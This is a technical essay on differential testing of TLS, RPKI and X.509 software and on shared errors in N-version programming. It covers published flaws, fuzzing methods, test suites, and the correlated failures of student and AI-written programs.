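  |  ClientKeyExchange / (no reply)
  v
KEY RECEIVED ===== Finished / ChangeCipherSpec, Finished =====> CONNECTED,
  |                        ** FORBIDDEN **                      client's data
  |  ChangeCipherSpec / (no reply)                              unencrypted
  v
ENCRYPTION ON
  |  Finished / ChangeCipherSpec, Finished
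  v
CONNECTED, data encrypted both ways
```

ChangeCipherSpec signals that the sender will encrypt everything from then on. On the forbidden path, the client omits this message and sends Finished unencrypted. The server should reject the handshake, but Java's library completed it. The server then encrypted its own data but accepted unencrypted data from the client, so anyone on the network could read or alter what the client sent.

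Java's client had a worse version of the flaw. After receiving a ServerHello, it would accept a Finished message at any point and start exchanging data, even if the server had never proved its identity. Oracle fixed this in January 2015. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues found the flaw independently and described it in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). They started with a correct state machine drawn up by hand and tested whether libraries accepted sequences with skipped or repeated messages.

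Some flaws showed up as extra states. The state machine learned from GnuTLS 3.3.8 had a second copy of part of the handshake. The client entered it by sending a heartbeat, a message that normally keeps a connection alive. The heartbeat erased the server's record of the handshake so far, so the hashes in the Finished messages no longer matched and the connection failed. If an attacker could make both sides erase their records at the same moment, the hashes would match again but would no longer protect the earlier messages. De Ruiter and Poll thought this would be difficult to time. After the repair, the learned machine had seven states instead of twelve.

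In OpenSSL 1.0.1j, a second ChangeCipherSpec message after the handshake made the server use the same keys in both directions. OpenSSL was one of three implementations, out of nine, with new security flaws. The other two were GnuTLS and Java's library.

All nine implementations gave different state machines, so reporting every difference would have been of little use. Many of the differences were only in the choice of alert, which the specification often leaves open. The researchers instead checked each machine for extra states and unexpected paths to the exchange of data. They used mostly their own knowledge of TLS as the oracle, so they could have found a forbidden path even if every library had the same one.

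The method treats each message as a single symbol, so it can't detect errors in how an implementation handles a message's contents. It would not have found MatrixSSL's mistake with the length fields or, as the researchers point out, the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL. The learned state machine may also be incomplete. The search for counterexamples was guaranteed to succeed only if the real machine had at most two more states than the hypothesis, so a back door that opens after 100 identical messages would stay hidden.

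### Learning from servers on the internet

State learning assumes that the same sequence of messages always gets the same reply. In a laboratory, testers can change the program to make this true. *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (Maehren, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) tried state learning on live websites, where testers could not change the program and network delays varied much more. A website may also spread its visitors over several servers that run different software, in which case there is no single state machine to learn.

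They chose 7,337 domains whose owners invite security researchers to test them. A scanner first worked out which features each server supported and how quickly it replied. The learner then began with a small alphabet and moved on to larger ones, up to 60 symbols, so that a later failure would not waste the earlier results.

The researchers waited at least 1.5 seconds after each connection to avoid overloading the servers. They stored all replies to avoid repeating queries, and skipped sequences that could not reveal anything new. In a laboratory test on OpenSSL, skipping those sequences reduced the connections needed for the first alphabet from 140,707 to 2,447. With a 1.5-second pause after each connection, this would cut the total waiting time from about 59 hours to about one hour.

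If a reply contradicted a stored one, the learner repeated the whole sequence seven times, stored the most common reply and started again with the corrected records. This is a vote among one server's replies to the same question, and has nothing to do with a majority of implementations. It works well for rare disturbances. If there are two possible replies and each attempt independently gives the wrong one with a probability of 10 percent, the chance of four or more wrong replies out of seven is

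Σₖ₌₄⁷ C(7,k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.3 percent.

With a probability of 40 percent, the vote is wrong 29 percent of the time. If a website splits its visitors equally between two programs, the vote is no better than a coin toss, and the learner may end up with a mixture of both.

The learner also increased its waiting time when contradictions became frequent, and stopped if the first alphabet took more than 24 hours or the second more than 72. It finished 1,285 (22 percent) of the 5,851 domains that supported TLS. The researchers added 19 that had got far enough to be useful, for a total of 1,304 state machines. The unfinished domains gave far more contradictory replies, so the results mainly describe servers that behave consistently.

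A program then checked each state machine against the message sequences that the TLS standards allow, so no second server was needed for comparison. The program marked the permitted paths and reported any message that left them without ending the connection, and any route that led back to them. The most common problem was mild and affected 465 domains, which ignored messages that they should have rejected.

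The most interesting flaw affected 11 domains that apparently used NetScaler, a Citrix product that handles connections on behalf of web servers. Their servers accepted two ClientHello messages in a row and acted on both, but included only the second in the hash for the Finished message. An attacker could therefore add options undetected, much as with MatrixSSL, by sending a ClientHello containing them just before the victim's own. The MatrixSSL flaw required a malformed message, but this one required two well-formed messages in the wrong order, so a test that sent a single ClientHello could not have exposed it.

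Two other domains reacted differently to an encrypted message depending on whether its padding, the filler at the end, was valid. An attacker may be able to decrypt data by sending altered messages and observing these reactions. Maehren and colleagues found few serious flaws, but they had chosen websites whose owners pay people to find flaws. The 1,304 domains also shared 835 IP addresses, and many of their state machines closely resembled the one for OpenSSL 3.4.0, so there were probably far fewer independent implementations than domains.

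### Fuzzing with a symbolic attacker

Puffin, whose TLS version is called tlspuffin, checks security properties as it fuzzes. It is based on the Dolev-Yao model, a standard description of an attacker used in the mathematical analysis of protocols. The attacker controls the network and can intercept, drop, reorder and replay messages, or build new ones from anything they know. They can't break the cryptography, so they can read an encrypted message only if they have the key.

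Puffin's test inputs are recipes for attacks. In one recipe, the attacker might take the random value from the server's first message, compute a key from it and send a Finished message encrypted with that key. The fuzzer might change the recipe by removing a step or using a value from a different connection. It turns the recipe into bytes only after making these changes, so the cryptography is valid unless the recipe specifies otherwise. This lets the fuzzer reach the later parts of a handshake, where AFLNet gets stuck.

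After each run, the fuzzer checks for crashes and for violations of the security properties. One property is that if a client treats a handshake with a particular server as complete, that server must have taken part. The forbidden path in Java's client violates this property, and a tester could detect the violation without comparing the client to another TLS library.

*Extending Puffin and Dolev-Yao Based Fuzzing to MbedTLS* (Lenaerts, 2026) reports that the tool can find errors in protocol logic as well as memory errors. Lenaerts had to write new code to connect it to Mbed TLS. The tester also needs a way to read the library's internal state, such as whom it has authenticated, and someone has to specify in advance the properties to check. The fuzzer will miss a flaw that doesn't cause a crash if nobody has thought of the property it violates.

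## Deciding which implementation is wrong

Finding a discrepancy often takes less time than deciding which implementation is wrong. Tools such as Chai can repeat the test to rule out chance differences, and shorten the input automatically. The tester then groups the discrepancies that seem to have the same cause, reads the specification and the source code, and asks the programs' maintainers whether they intended the behaviour.

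In *The Fault in Our Drafts*, Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) examined a large set of discrepancies in RPKI, the routing security system whose validators CAT also tested. They wanted to know how many came from the specification rather than from programmers' mistakes.

### Three validators for one routing system

Networks use BGP to tell one another which blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, they can deliver traffic to. BGP can't check these announcements, so a network can announce someone else's prefix and receive traffic meant for that prefix. Validators download the signed records of who may announce each prefix, check them and pass the valid ones to routers. If a validator wrongly rejects a record, the routers that rely on that validator treat the prefix as unprotected.

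About 50 RFCs define RPKI. Jacobsen and colleagues tested the three most popular validators, Routinator (about 72 percent of users), rpki-client (about 21 percent) and Fort (about 5 percent). They extended an existing fuzzer and ran it for three one-hour sessions on each type of RPKI object, producing about 20 million test objects. The fuzzer kept the objects' structure valid. It also gave each test repository a record with its own network number and prefix, which identified the repository in the validators' output.

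After one minute, more than 99 percent of the reported inconsistencies were duplicates. The researchers therefore grouped the reports by the type of object, which validators had accepted it, the error messages, and the lines of code that raised the errors. The lines of code help separate flaws that produce the same verdicts and vague message. Grouping left 61 distinct inconsistencies, and longer runs found no more.

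The researchers also ran the validators side by side on the real RPKI records. The three outputs differed in most runs, but usually because records had changed between one validator's download and the next. To filter out these cases, the researchers used a crawler that downloaded everything without validating it. Only two persistent causes remained. Fort didn't check that the serial numbers on manifests increased, so it accepted up to five entries that the others dropped. Routinator didn't download from addresses that included a port number, so it missed 11 entries.

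### When the standard is at fault

Jacobsen and colleagues traced 23 of the 61 inconsistencies to flaws in the RFCs. For each inconsistency, they searched the RFCs for the relevant terms, checked the published corrections and compared the wording with what the validators did. For each flaw, they then wrote a test with a single oddity, which serves the same purpose as shortening a fuzzer's input.

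Some of the RFCs contradict themselves. The RFC for RPKI certificates first requires that any extension it doesn't mention be absent and later allows a program to ignore non-critical extensions it doesn't recognise. Someone reported the conflict in an official erratum, but the RFC still contains it.

In other cases, the RFCs give no instructions. Validators can download a list of changes instead of the whole repository, but the RFC doesn't specify what to do if the list contains the same entry twice. Routinator responds by downloading the whole repository, rpki-client switches to a different download protocol, and Fort ignores the duplicate and applies the changes. None of these responses is a programming error, because the RFC doesn't define a correct one.

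The flaw with the largest known effect was an undefined word. The RFC for RPKI certificates forbids any field that it doesn't list, but never defines "field". A certificate's issuer name is made up of attributes. The RFC requires a common name and allows a serial number, but Amazon's certificates also included an organisation name.

The organisation name is forbidden if attributes count as part of a field's permitted value. Otherwise, the RFC has no rule about it and the general certificate rules of RFC 5280 apply. These require programs to be prepared to receive an organisation name but don't explain what that involves. Fort's developers chose the first reading, so Fort treated more than 6,000 Amazon prefixes as unprotected. The study's introduction describes this as a problem with extensions, but its detailed account is about the issuer's name.

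Amazon's prefixes no longer cause a disagreement. When Jacobsen and colleagues tested the attribute again, rpki-client had also started to reject it, so only Routinator still accepted it. A majority vote among the three implementations would have judged Fort wrong before that change and would judge Routinator wrong now, although the wording of the RFC hasn't changed.

The other 38 inconsistencies arose because a validator didn't follow a clear requirement. In 20 of these cases, it failed to check a value. For example, Routinator doesn't check that a certificate's issuer name matches the subject of the certificate above it. This does no harm at present because Routinator, unlike the other two validators, doesn't use these names to find the certificate above. The researchers warn that such checks can become important later, when new features use the values. They recommend that future standards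 place stricter requirements on the people who issue records than on the programs that read them. They also recommend that validators should enforce a rule only where security or operation depends on it.

### How much blame the standard deserves

The figure of 23 depends on what counts as a flaw. Jacobsen and colleagues count any choice a standard leaves to programmers as a flaw unless every option leads to the same validation result. This definition makes sense for RPKI, whose purpose is to give every network the same answer. It would be too strict for web certificates, where RFC 5280 deliberately makes some features optional and two correct libraries can disagree, as some did in the frankencerts study.

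The conference reviewers who accepted the paper raised a similar concern. They asked whether the RFCs had caused the differences or whether developers had made different choices.

At least one example supports the reviewers. The researchers gave the validators a record whose network number was the single byte 0xFF. The encoding stores integers in two's complement, where a leading 1 bit makes a number negative, so this byte means 255 − 256 = −1. Routinator and rpki-client rejected the record because a network number can't be negative. Fort read the byte as 255, a valid network number. The study blames the RFC for not limiting the number, but a limit would not have prevented Fort's error, because Fort misread the byte before any limit could apply.

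### Counting votes

Fort was the only implementation whose result differed on the negative number, and it was wrong. In another test, the researchers wrote a block of addresses as a range where the standard requires a prefix. Only Fort rejected the certificate, and this time it was right.

A simple calculation shows why testers still look at the lone dissenter first. Suppose there is one correct verdict and each of k programs independently gets it wrong with probability p. The odds that the dissenter is wrong, rather than all the others, are

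p(1 − p)^(k−1) : (1 − p)p^(k−1), or ((1 − p)/p)^(k−2) to 1.

With p = 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1 for three programs and 6,561 to 1 for six. But fuzzers search for inputs that programs handle badly, so p may be higher for the inputs they find. If half of all programmers would misread the rule, the odds are even however many programs there are. The calculation also assumes that the programs' errors are independent, which is often untrue.

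For instance, Jacobsen and colleagues tested a certificate that listed two neighbouring prefixes instead of combining them into one. Fort and rpki-client rejected it and Routinator accepted it, so the vote was two to one. But Fort and rpki-client both use OpenSSL for this check, so both rejections came from the same code.

Larger comparisons have the same problem. *ParsEval* (Tatschner, Peters and colleagues, 2024) ran 186,576,846 real certificates through the parsers of six libraries. wolfSSL and Mbed TLS each rejected about 13 percent, while the other four each rejected at most 0.03 percent. About 98 percent of the certificates that the two rejected for invalid values were the same. The researchers suspect that the two libraries share code or design decisions, so their agreement may count for little more than one vote.

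Some disagreements split the libraries evenly. Seventeen certificates had invalid parameters for ECDSA, a signature algorithm. Mbed TLS, wolfSSL and Go's standard library rejected all 17, while GnuTLS, OpenSSL and Python's cryptography library accepted them. A newer version of wolfSSL, built with all its optional features, rejected only three, so four of the six libraries accepted the other 14. The same version built with its default settings still rejected all 17, so the majority on those 14 certificates depended on wolfSSL's build settings.

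A program can also accept an input because it never checked for the problem. Four libraries rejected 160 certificates with invalid version numbers, but GnuTLS and OpenSSL accepted them because their parsers don't check the version number. OpenSSL's parser appears to check only the encoding and leave the rest to later stages, so its acceptance is little evidence that a certificate is valid. Only Go rejected 5,025 certificates because of malformed web addresses, but it also seemed to be the only library that checked the addresses at this stage.

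In RPKI, a tester who trusted the majority would have reported a validator for following the standard. One RFC requires a validator to keep downloading from a repository whose HTTPS certificate is invalid, because the records carry their own signatures. According to Jacobsen and colleagues, no current validator does this. An older one that did, from the European address registry RIPE, received an entry in the public database of vulnerabilities for ignoring certificate errors.

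### Turning disagreements into fixed tests

Once someone has decided the right answer for an input, the two can become a permanent test. Trail of Bits' *We build X.509 chains so you don’t have to* (2024) describes x509-limbo, a suite of such tests. The security company developed it while writing new certificate validation code for Python's cryptography library. It ran the tests on existing libraries first, to learn what they did and which rules they had relaxed.

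Each test contains the trusted roots, any intermediates, the website's certificate and an expected result, SUCCESS or FAILURE. It can also set the date and the website's name. A test's identifier shows which rules it follows, with "rfc5280" for RFC 5280 and "webpki" for the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certification authorities and browser makers that sets requirements for certificates on the public web. According to Go's *x509limbo* (2026), a test can also have an importance level, a tag such as "pedantic", and a list of tests it contradicts.

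A fixed test can expose an error that every library makes, because it doesn't depend on the libraries disagreeing. A test written for a bug in one library can also help other projects. Woodruff (2024), in *Implementing X.509 path validation for Python*, reports that some bugs got into the new Python code despite the testing. The team wrote an x509-limbo test for each one, and these tests revealed bugs in other libraries.

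But somebody has to choose the suite's expected results, and some of the choices are debatable. Suppose a certificate's last valid moment is 12:00:00. Half a second later, it has expired if the program compares exact times, but not if it compares whole seconds. The expected result is acceptance, although according to the test's description, neither reading is clearly correct. In two other tests, the expected result is rejection, even though the certificate chains are documented in the suite as complying with the standard. These chains contain so many name constraints that a library with a slow algorithm would hit its safety limit. Go's algorithm can handle them, so Go accepts the chains and fails the tests.

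### Asking the maintainers

The x509-limbo website lists each library's anomalies, the tests where its result differs from the expected one. In January 2024, William Woodruff of Trail of Bits reported Go's anomalies to the Go developers in *crypto/x509* (woodruffw, 2024), an issue on their public tracker. He expected many of them to be intentional, since every library seemed to ignore some of the rules. He singled out those where Go accepted a chain that the other libraries rejected, so the vote helped to decide what to ask about first.

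Roland Shoemaker, a Go developer, searched a database of publicly trusted certificates to see how many broke each rule. He found none with a critical subject key identifier, an extension that should never be critical. Forty-six certificates, including many important roots, had a serial number of zero, and 1,196 website certificates lacked an identifier for the issuer's key. Go's developers started rejecting certificates with critical subject key identifiers and made no change for the other two violations.

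Another anomaly was a certificate for the name "*", with nothing after the wildcard. Most libraries would not match it to any website, and only Go matched it to single-word names such as "test". Woodruff argued that the standard required at least one more part in the name, and Go's developers corrected the error in May 2024.

### Go's list of exceptions

Go's developers added x509-limbo to their tests in 2026, and it is part of Go 1.27, released in August. According to Go's *crypto/internal/cryptotest*, they first recorded all the known differences as exceptions, so they could start catching new errors without fixing the old ones. They then wrote a reason beside each exception.

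The resulting file, published by Go (2026), lists 48 tests where Go accepts a chain that it should reject according to the suite, and four where it rejects a chain that it should accept. The developers marked eight of these 52 differences as work to do. They defend the other 44 for various reasons:

- Nine tests concern the old common name field, which Go deliberately ignores when it checks a website's name.
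- One would require Go to carry a list of domain endings such as .co.uk, which the developers don't want in the standard library.
- Three concern whether an extension should be critical, where none of the other libraries that the suite covers enforces the rule either.
- One concerns self-issued certificates, in which an authority signs a certificate for itself. RFC 5280 leaves these out of the limit on path length, but Go counts them because its developers think the exemption weakens the limit.

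The Python library also counts self-issued certificates, and Trail of Bits notes that most software ignores the RFC's exemption for them. A tester who compared Go and Python only with each other would miss that both violate the RFC. The developers of both libraries chose to count these certificates deliberately.

If someone fixes one of the 48 wrong acceptances, Go's test doesn't report that the exception for it is out of date. Unless somebody removes the exception, the same error could return unnoticed. The test also counts any rejection as correct when the suite expects one, whatever the reason. A comment in the file describes a third chain, which has a huge number of name constraints. Go rejects it as expected, but only because the website's certificate lacks the modern list of names.

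### A certification authority's certificate on a website

Differences are hardest to settle when two standards conflict. Some private networks install a certification authority's own certificate on the server instead of a separate one for the website. RFC 5280 implicitly allows this, which is also why GnuTLS was right about path lengths in 2014, but the CA/Browser Forum forbids it.

The suite includes a test for each view. A library passes "rfc5280::ca-as-leaf" if it accepts an authority's certificate in place of the website's, and passes "webpki::ca-as-leaf" if it rejects one. A library can pass both only if it has a separate mode for each set of rules.

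Python's cryptography library rejects such certificates, so its developers skip the first test. A comment in Debian's copy of the library's test file, *test_limbo.py*, cites the CA/Browser Forum's ban as the reason. It adds that two Rust validators, webpki and rustls, also reject the certificates, while Go and OpenSSL do not. Go's developers accept the certificates and list the second test as an exception because enforcing the ban could break servers whose only certificate is a self-signed authority certificate.

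Differential testing would report this disagreement every time, with Go and OpenSSL on one side and Python and the Rust validators on the other. Reading the code wouldn't show which side is wrong, because the code on both sides does what its developers intended. Python's library prioritizes the rules for public websites, while Go also has to work on private networks, where those rules don't apply.

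### When a stricter check breaks a working system

Fixing a difference can do more damage than leaving it. If a library starts rejecting certificates it used to accept, websites and internal systems that use them stop working, even if nobody was attacking them. Trail of Bits explains that administrators often test their certificates only with OpenSSL and complain when another library rejects them, so the other library's developers tend to accept them too. Woodruff used the term "break budget" for the amount of breakage users would tolerate, and found that working it out was harder than writing the validation code.

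Negative serial numbers show how hard it is to estimate what enforcing a rule will break. RFC 5280 forbids them, and Go's developers could find only one trusted certificate on the public web that had one. Go began rejecting such certificates in May 2024. A user then reported that Go had failed on a Catalan authority's root certificate, which had a negative serial number and came with an older version of Debian, a Linux distribution. The authority had reissued the root with a valid number in 2012, and Mozilla had since stopped trusting the old root. Filippo Valsorda, one of the Go developers who had approved the change, replied that such an outdated list of roots was itself a security problem. In January 2025, the developers of Python's library were still only warning about negative serial numbers, because Microsoft's list of trusted roots included a certificate with one.

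Go's developers also tried to enforce the 20-byte limit on serial numbers. Shoemaker had found only seven public certificates that exceeded it, but the developers withdrew the check because it broke so many private systems. Certificates that companies issue for their own use don't appear in a search of public ones.

In October 2025, Go's developers tightened the rules for domain names in certificates as part of a security fix. Reinhard (2025) warned Debian packagers that Go 1.25.2 would no longer accept an empty domain name and that several packages would probably fail to build. The developers soon reversed many of the new checks, saying they had caused "significant breakage". Go itself had previously let people create certificates with names that the new checks rejected. Go still accepts underscores in domain names, which an x509-limbo test requires it to reject, and that test is one of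 the eight that its developers have marked as work to do.

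## Errors that independent implementations share

When two or more implementations share an error, they give the same wrong output, so comparing them does not reveal it. For example, Go's and Python's libraries handle self-issued certificates the same way, and both depart from the standard.

Comparing implementations alone can't show how common shared errors are, because counting them requires a reference answer for every input. The classic count comes from research on N-version programming, a way of making software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Some systems have only two versions and switch to a safe state when they differ. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed.

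If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together about once in ten billion hours. That is more than a million years, so nobody can confirm the figure by running the pair. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for programs this reliable. But an experiment can show that less reliable programs do not fail independently.

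### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), ran that experiment with nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The program had to check 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another.

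Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the mistakes that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests.

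The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1 percent of the inputs. But they often failed together:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from the programs' individual failure rates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

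Programmers working far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one input, so comparing all 27 would have exposed every recorded failure. Shared errors are a greater danger in a comparison of two or three programs. An error common to all 27 programs and the gold program would not have appeared in the figures, though Knight and Leveson thought this very unlikely.

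### Mistakes in geometry

The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the programs worked with limited precision and gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Other students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking at the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

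Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, attribute the overlap partly to ambiguous specifications. Knight and Leveson had rejected this explanation. They had reused the specification from an earlier experiment after rewriting it to remove the problems found there, and they believed that none of the common faults came from an ambiguity. Clearer standards would therefore not remove all shared errors.

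In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models and asked each to write one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When those 48 programs were run on a million random inputs, two or more of them failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

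Most of the overlap came from one mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 10, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the specification seems clear enough on this requirement.

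Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence yet for N-version programming with coding agents. However, 27 of the 48 programs never failed alone, and a group with at least two of those always has a correct majority. Such groups make up 10,296 of the 11,844 that never failed. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419, so voting removed the mistakes of individual programs but had almost no effect on the shared one.

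### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, disputed the 1986 result for years, as did three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics described the programs as casual classroom work with too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs failed on only 0.07 percent of inputs on average. In one of the UCLA experiments, the average failure rate was 27 percent, although Knight and Leveson conceded that its inputs may have been unusually difficult.

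Another complaint was that the six-page specification gave programmers little room to differ, whereas a later UCLA experiment used a 64-page one. According to the reply, the UCLA document was long because it specified which algorithms and data structures to use, which leaves less room for differences. Both programs were tiny by industrial standards.

The critics also pointed out that the UCLA team had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before accepting its programs. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted faults, but the question was whether programs failed on the same inputs. Many of the simultaneous failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, then collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities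 and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Mark Joseph, another of the critics, objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if most of the programs make similar errors. If they fail in different ways, the system can at least detect the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when it needs one has failed too. That is a fair reply for an aircraft in flight, but Joseph's point matters for differential testing, where programs that fail in different ways produce different outputs and somebody will investigate. Comparing the failing programs could therefore have missed at most the 1,255 simultaneous failures.

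Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures were not independent for the problem they studied. Their experiment doesn't show how often large programs written by professional teams fail together.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The students never compared notes, so it may seem odd that their failures were not independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that separate work is not enough. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If a tester picks two of these programmers at random, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

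P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies from one input to another. Independence would give p² alone. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so two programmers picked in this way fail together more often than independence predicts unless every input is equally hard.

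Suppose that every program handles 99 percent of inputs correctly, and half of all programs fail on each of the other 1 percent. Each program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025 percent of inputs. Here they both fail on an average of 0.25 percent (a quarter of the hard inputs), which is a hundred times as often. This fits what the students told Knight and Leveson, who asked them which parts of the problem had been hardest and got surprisingly similar answers.

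Comparing more programs helps a tester find shared errors, but the gain is slow on the hardest inputs. If 90 percent of programmers would get an input wrong in the same way, three programs all get it wrong 73 percent of the time, and ten still do 35 percent of the time. If every programmer would get it wrong in the same way, adding programs doesn't help.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Inputs that are hard with method A may be easy with method B, so each method has its own θ:

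P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, suppose that the programmers using method B have trouble with a different 1 percent of inputs. The two programs then never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* by generalising a model of hardware failures. In practice, it is hard to find two methods that differ in this way.

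### How much a comparison can miss

For two particular systems, the rate of shared error depends on how often each is wrong and how far their errors coincide. Let E₁ be 1 when the first system is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. Their averages are the error rates p₁ and p₂, and their variances are p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂). The error correlation r measures how far the two systems fail on the same inputs, beyond what chance would produce:

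r = (P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Rearranging this gives the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for pairs of AI models:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The probability that both systems are wrong, P(both wrong), can't exceed the smaller of their error rates, p₁ and p₂, because every input that both get wrong is also one that the better system gets wrong. A comparison exposes a share of the better system's errors equal to 1 − P(both wrong) / min(p₁, p₂).

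Suppose that one system is wrong on 10 percent of inputs and the other on 5 percent. In 10,000 tests, the worse system makes 1,000 errors and the better one makes 500:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Disagreements | Better system's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (0.5%) | 1,400 | 450 (90%) |
| 0.3 | 246 (2.5%) | 1,008 | 254 (51%) |
| 0.69 (maximum) | 500 (5%) | 500 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.3, which is in the range that Gorbett and colleagues measured for AI models, is enough to hide about half of the better system's errors. The correlation can't reach 1 here because the worse system makes errors that the better one doesn't. At the highest possible correlation, the tester still sees 500 disagreements, but the worse system is at fault in all of them, so the tester could easily conclude that the better system makes no mistakes.

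These figures are for outputs with only two possible values, such as accept and reject, where two systems that are both wrong must agree. With more possible values, two systems can be wrong in different ways, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the errors that stay hidden. This is another reason to compare error codes as well as verdicts.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe something that varies from input to input, and their model illustrates the problem. In the example where 1 percent of inputs are hard, two average programs have an error correlation of about 0.5. If a fuzzer generates only the hard inputs, each program fails half of the time and both fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if their failures were independent. The correlation falls to zero while the rate of shared error rises from 0.25 percent to 25 percent. A correlation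 measured on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to what a fuzzer will miss.

### Faults that stay hidden only for a while

A tester doesn't need to catch every failure, since one is enough to find the fault. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, reports a study with Susan Brilliant of how much longer this takes by comparison than with a perfect oracle. Suppose that a fault causes a failure with probability p in each test, and that in a share v of those failures the other program gives the same wrong output. A perfect oracle needs 1/p tests on average to expose the fault, while comparison needs at most

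1 / ((1 − v)p).

If a fault makes one program fail one test in 10,000, and a second program gives the same wrong output in 90 percent of those failures, comparing the two takes up to 100,000 tests to reveal the fault instead of 10,000. Walz and Sikora's TLS fuzzer could run 100,000 tests in half an hour.

The delay is usually shorter, because the tester may find and fix the other program's fault first. If the two faults cause failures equally often, the average falls to 55,000 tests. In a more extreme case, forgetting about 180 degrees made one student's program fail 231 times and another's only 37 times, always on inputs where the first program failed too. Even if the wrong outputs had always matched, comparing the two programs would have exposed the first one's fault on the other 194 inputs. Correcting that fault would then have made the second program's 37 failures visible.

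Comparison never finds a pair of faults that always cause the same wrong output on exactly the same inputs. According to Brilliant and Knight, faults with identical failure behaviour were very rare in the students' programs. Such faults seem to be much more common in programs written by AI agents. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 21 programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

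### Where protocol software gets its shared errors

The most obvious source of shared errors is copied code. LibreSSL and BoringSSL both began in 2014 as forks of OpenSSL. All three have changed a lot since then, but an old fault can survive in any part that nobody has rewritten. In *Systematic Parsing of X.509*, Barenghi, Mainardi and Pelosi (2018) used a syntax flaw in some existing certificates to impersonate someone else, and the attack worked on both OpenSSL and BoringSSL. Products with no common history can also rely on the same library, as two of the three RPKI validators do for one of their checks.

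Programmers working independently still read the same standard, and they can share an error if they all misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. If they interpret it differently, it produces a discrepancy instead. Rules that are clear but hard to implement, such as the circle test, can also cause shared errors.

Example code and tests are a third source of shared errors. Developers who adapt the same published example copy its mistakes. If a popular test suite expects the wrong result, every library that passes the test has the same error. Pressure to stay compatible with OpenSSL can spread its errors to other libraries.

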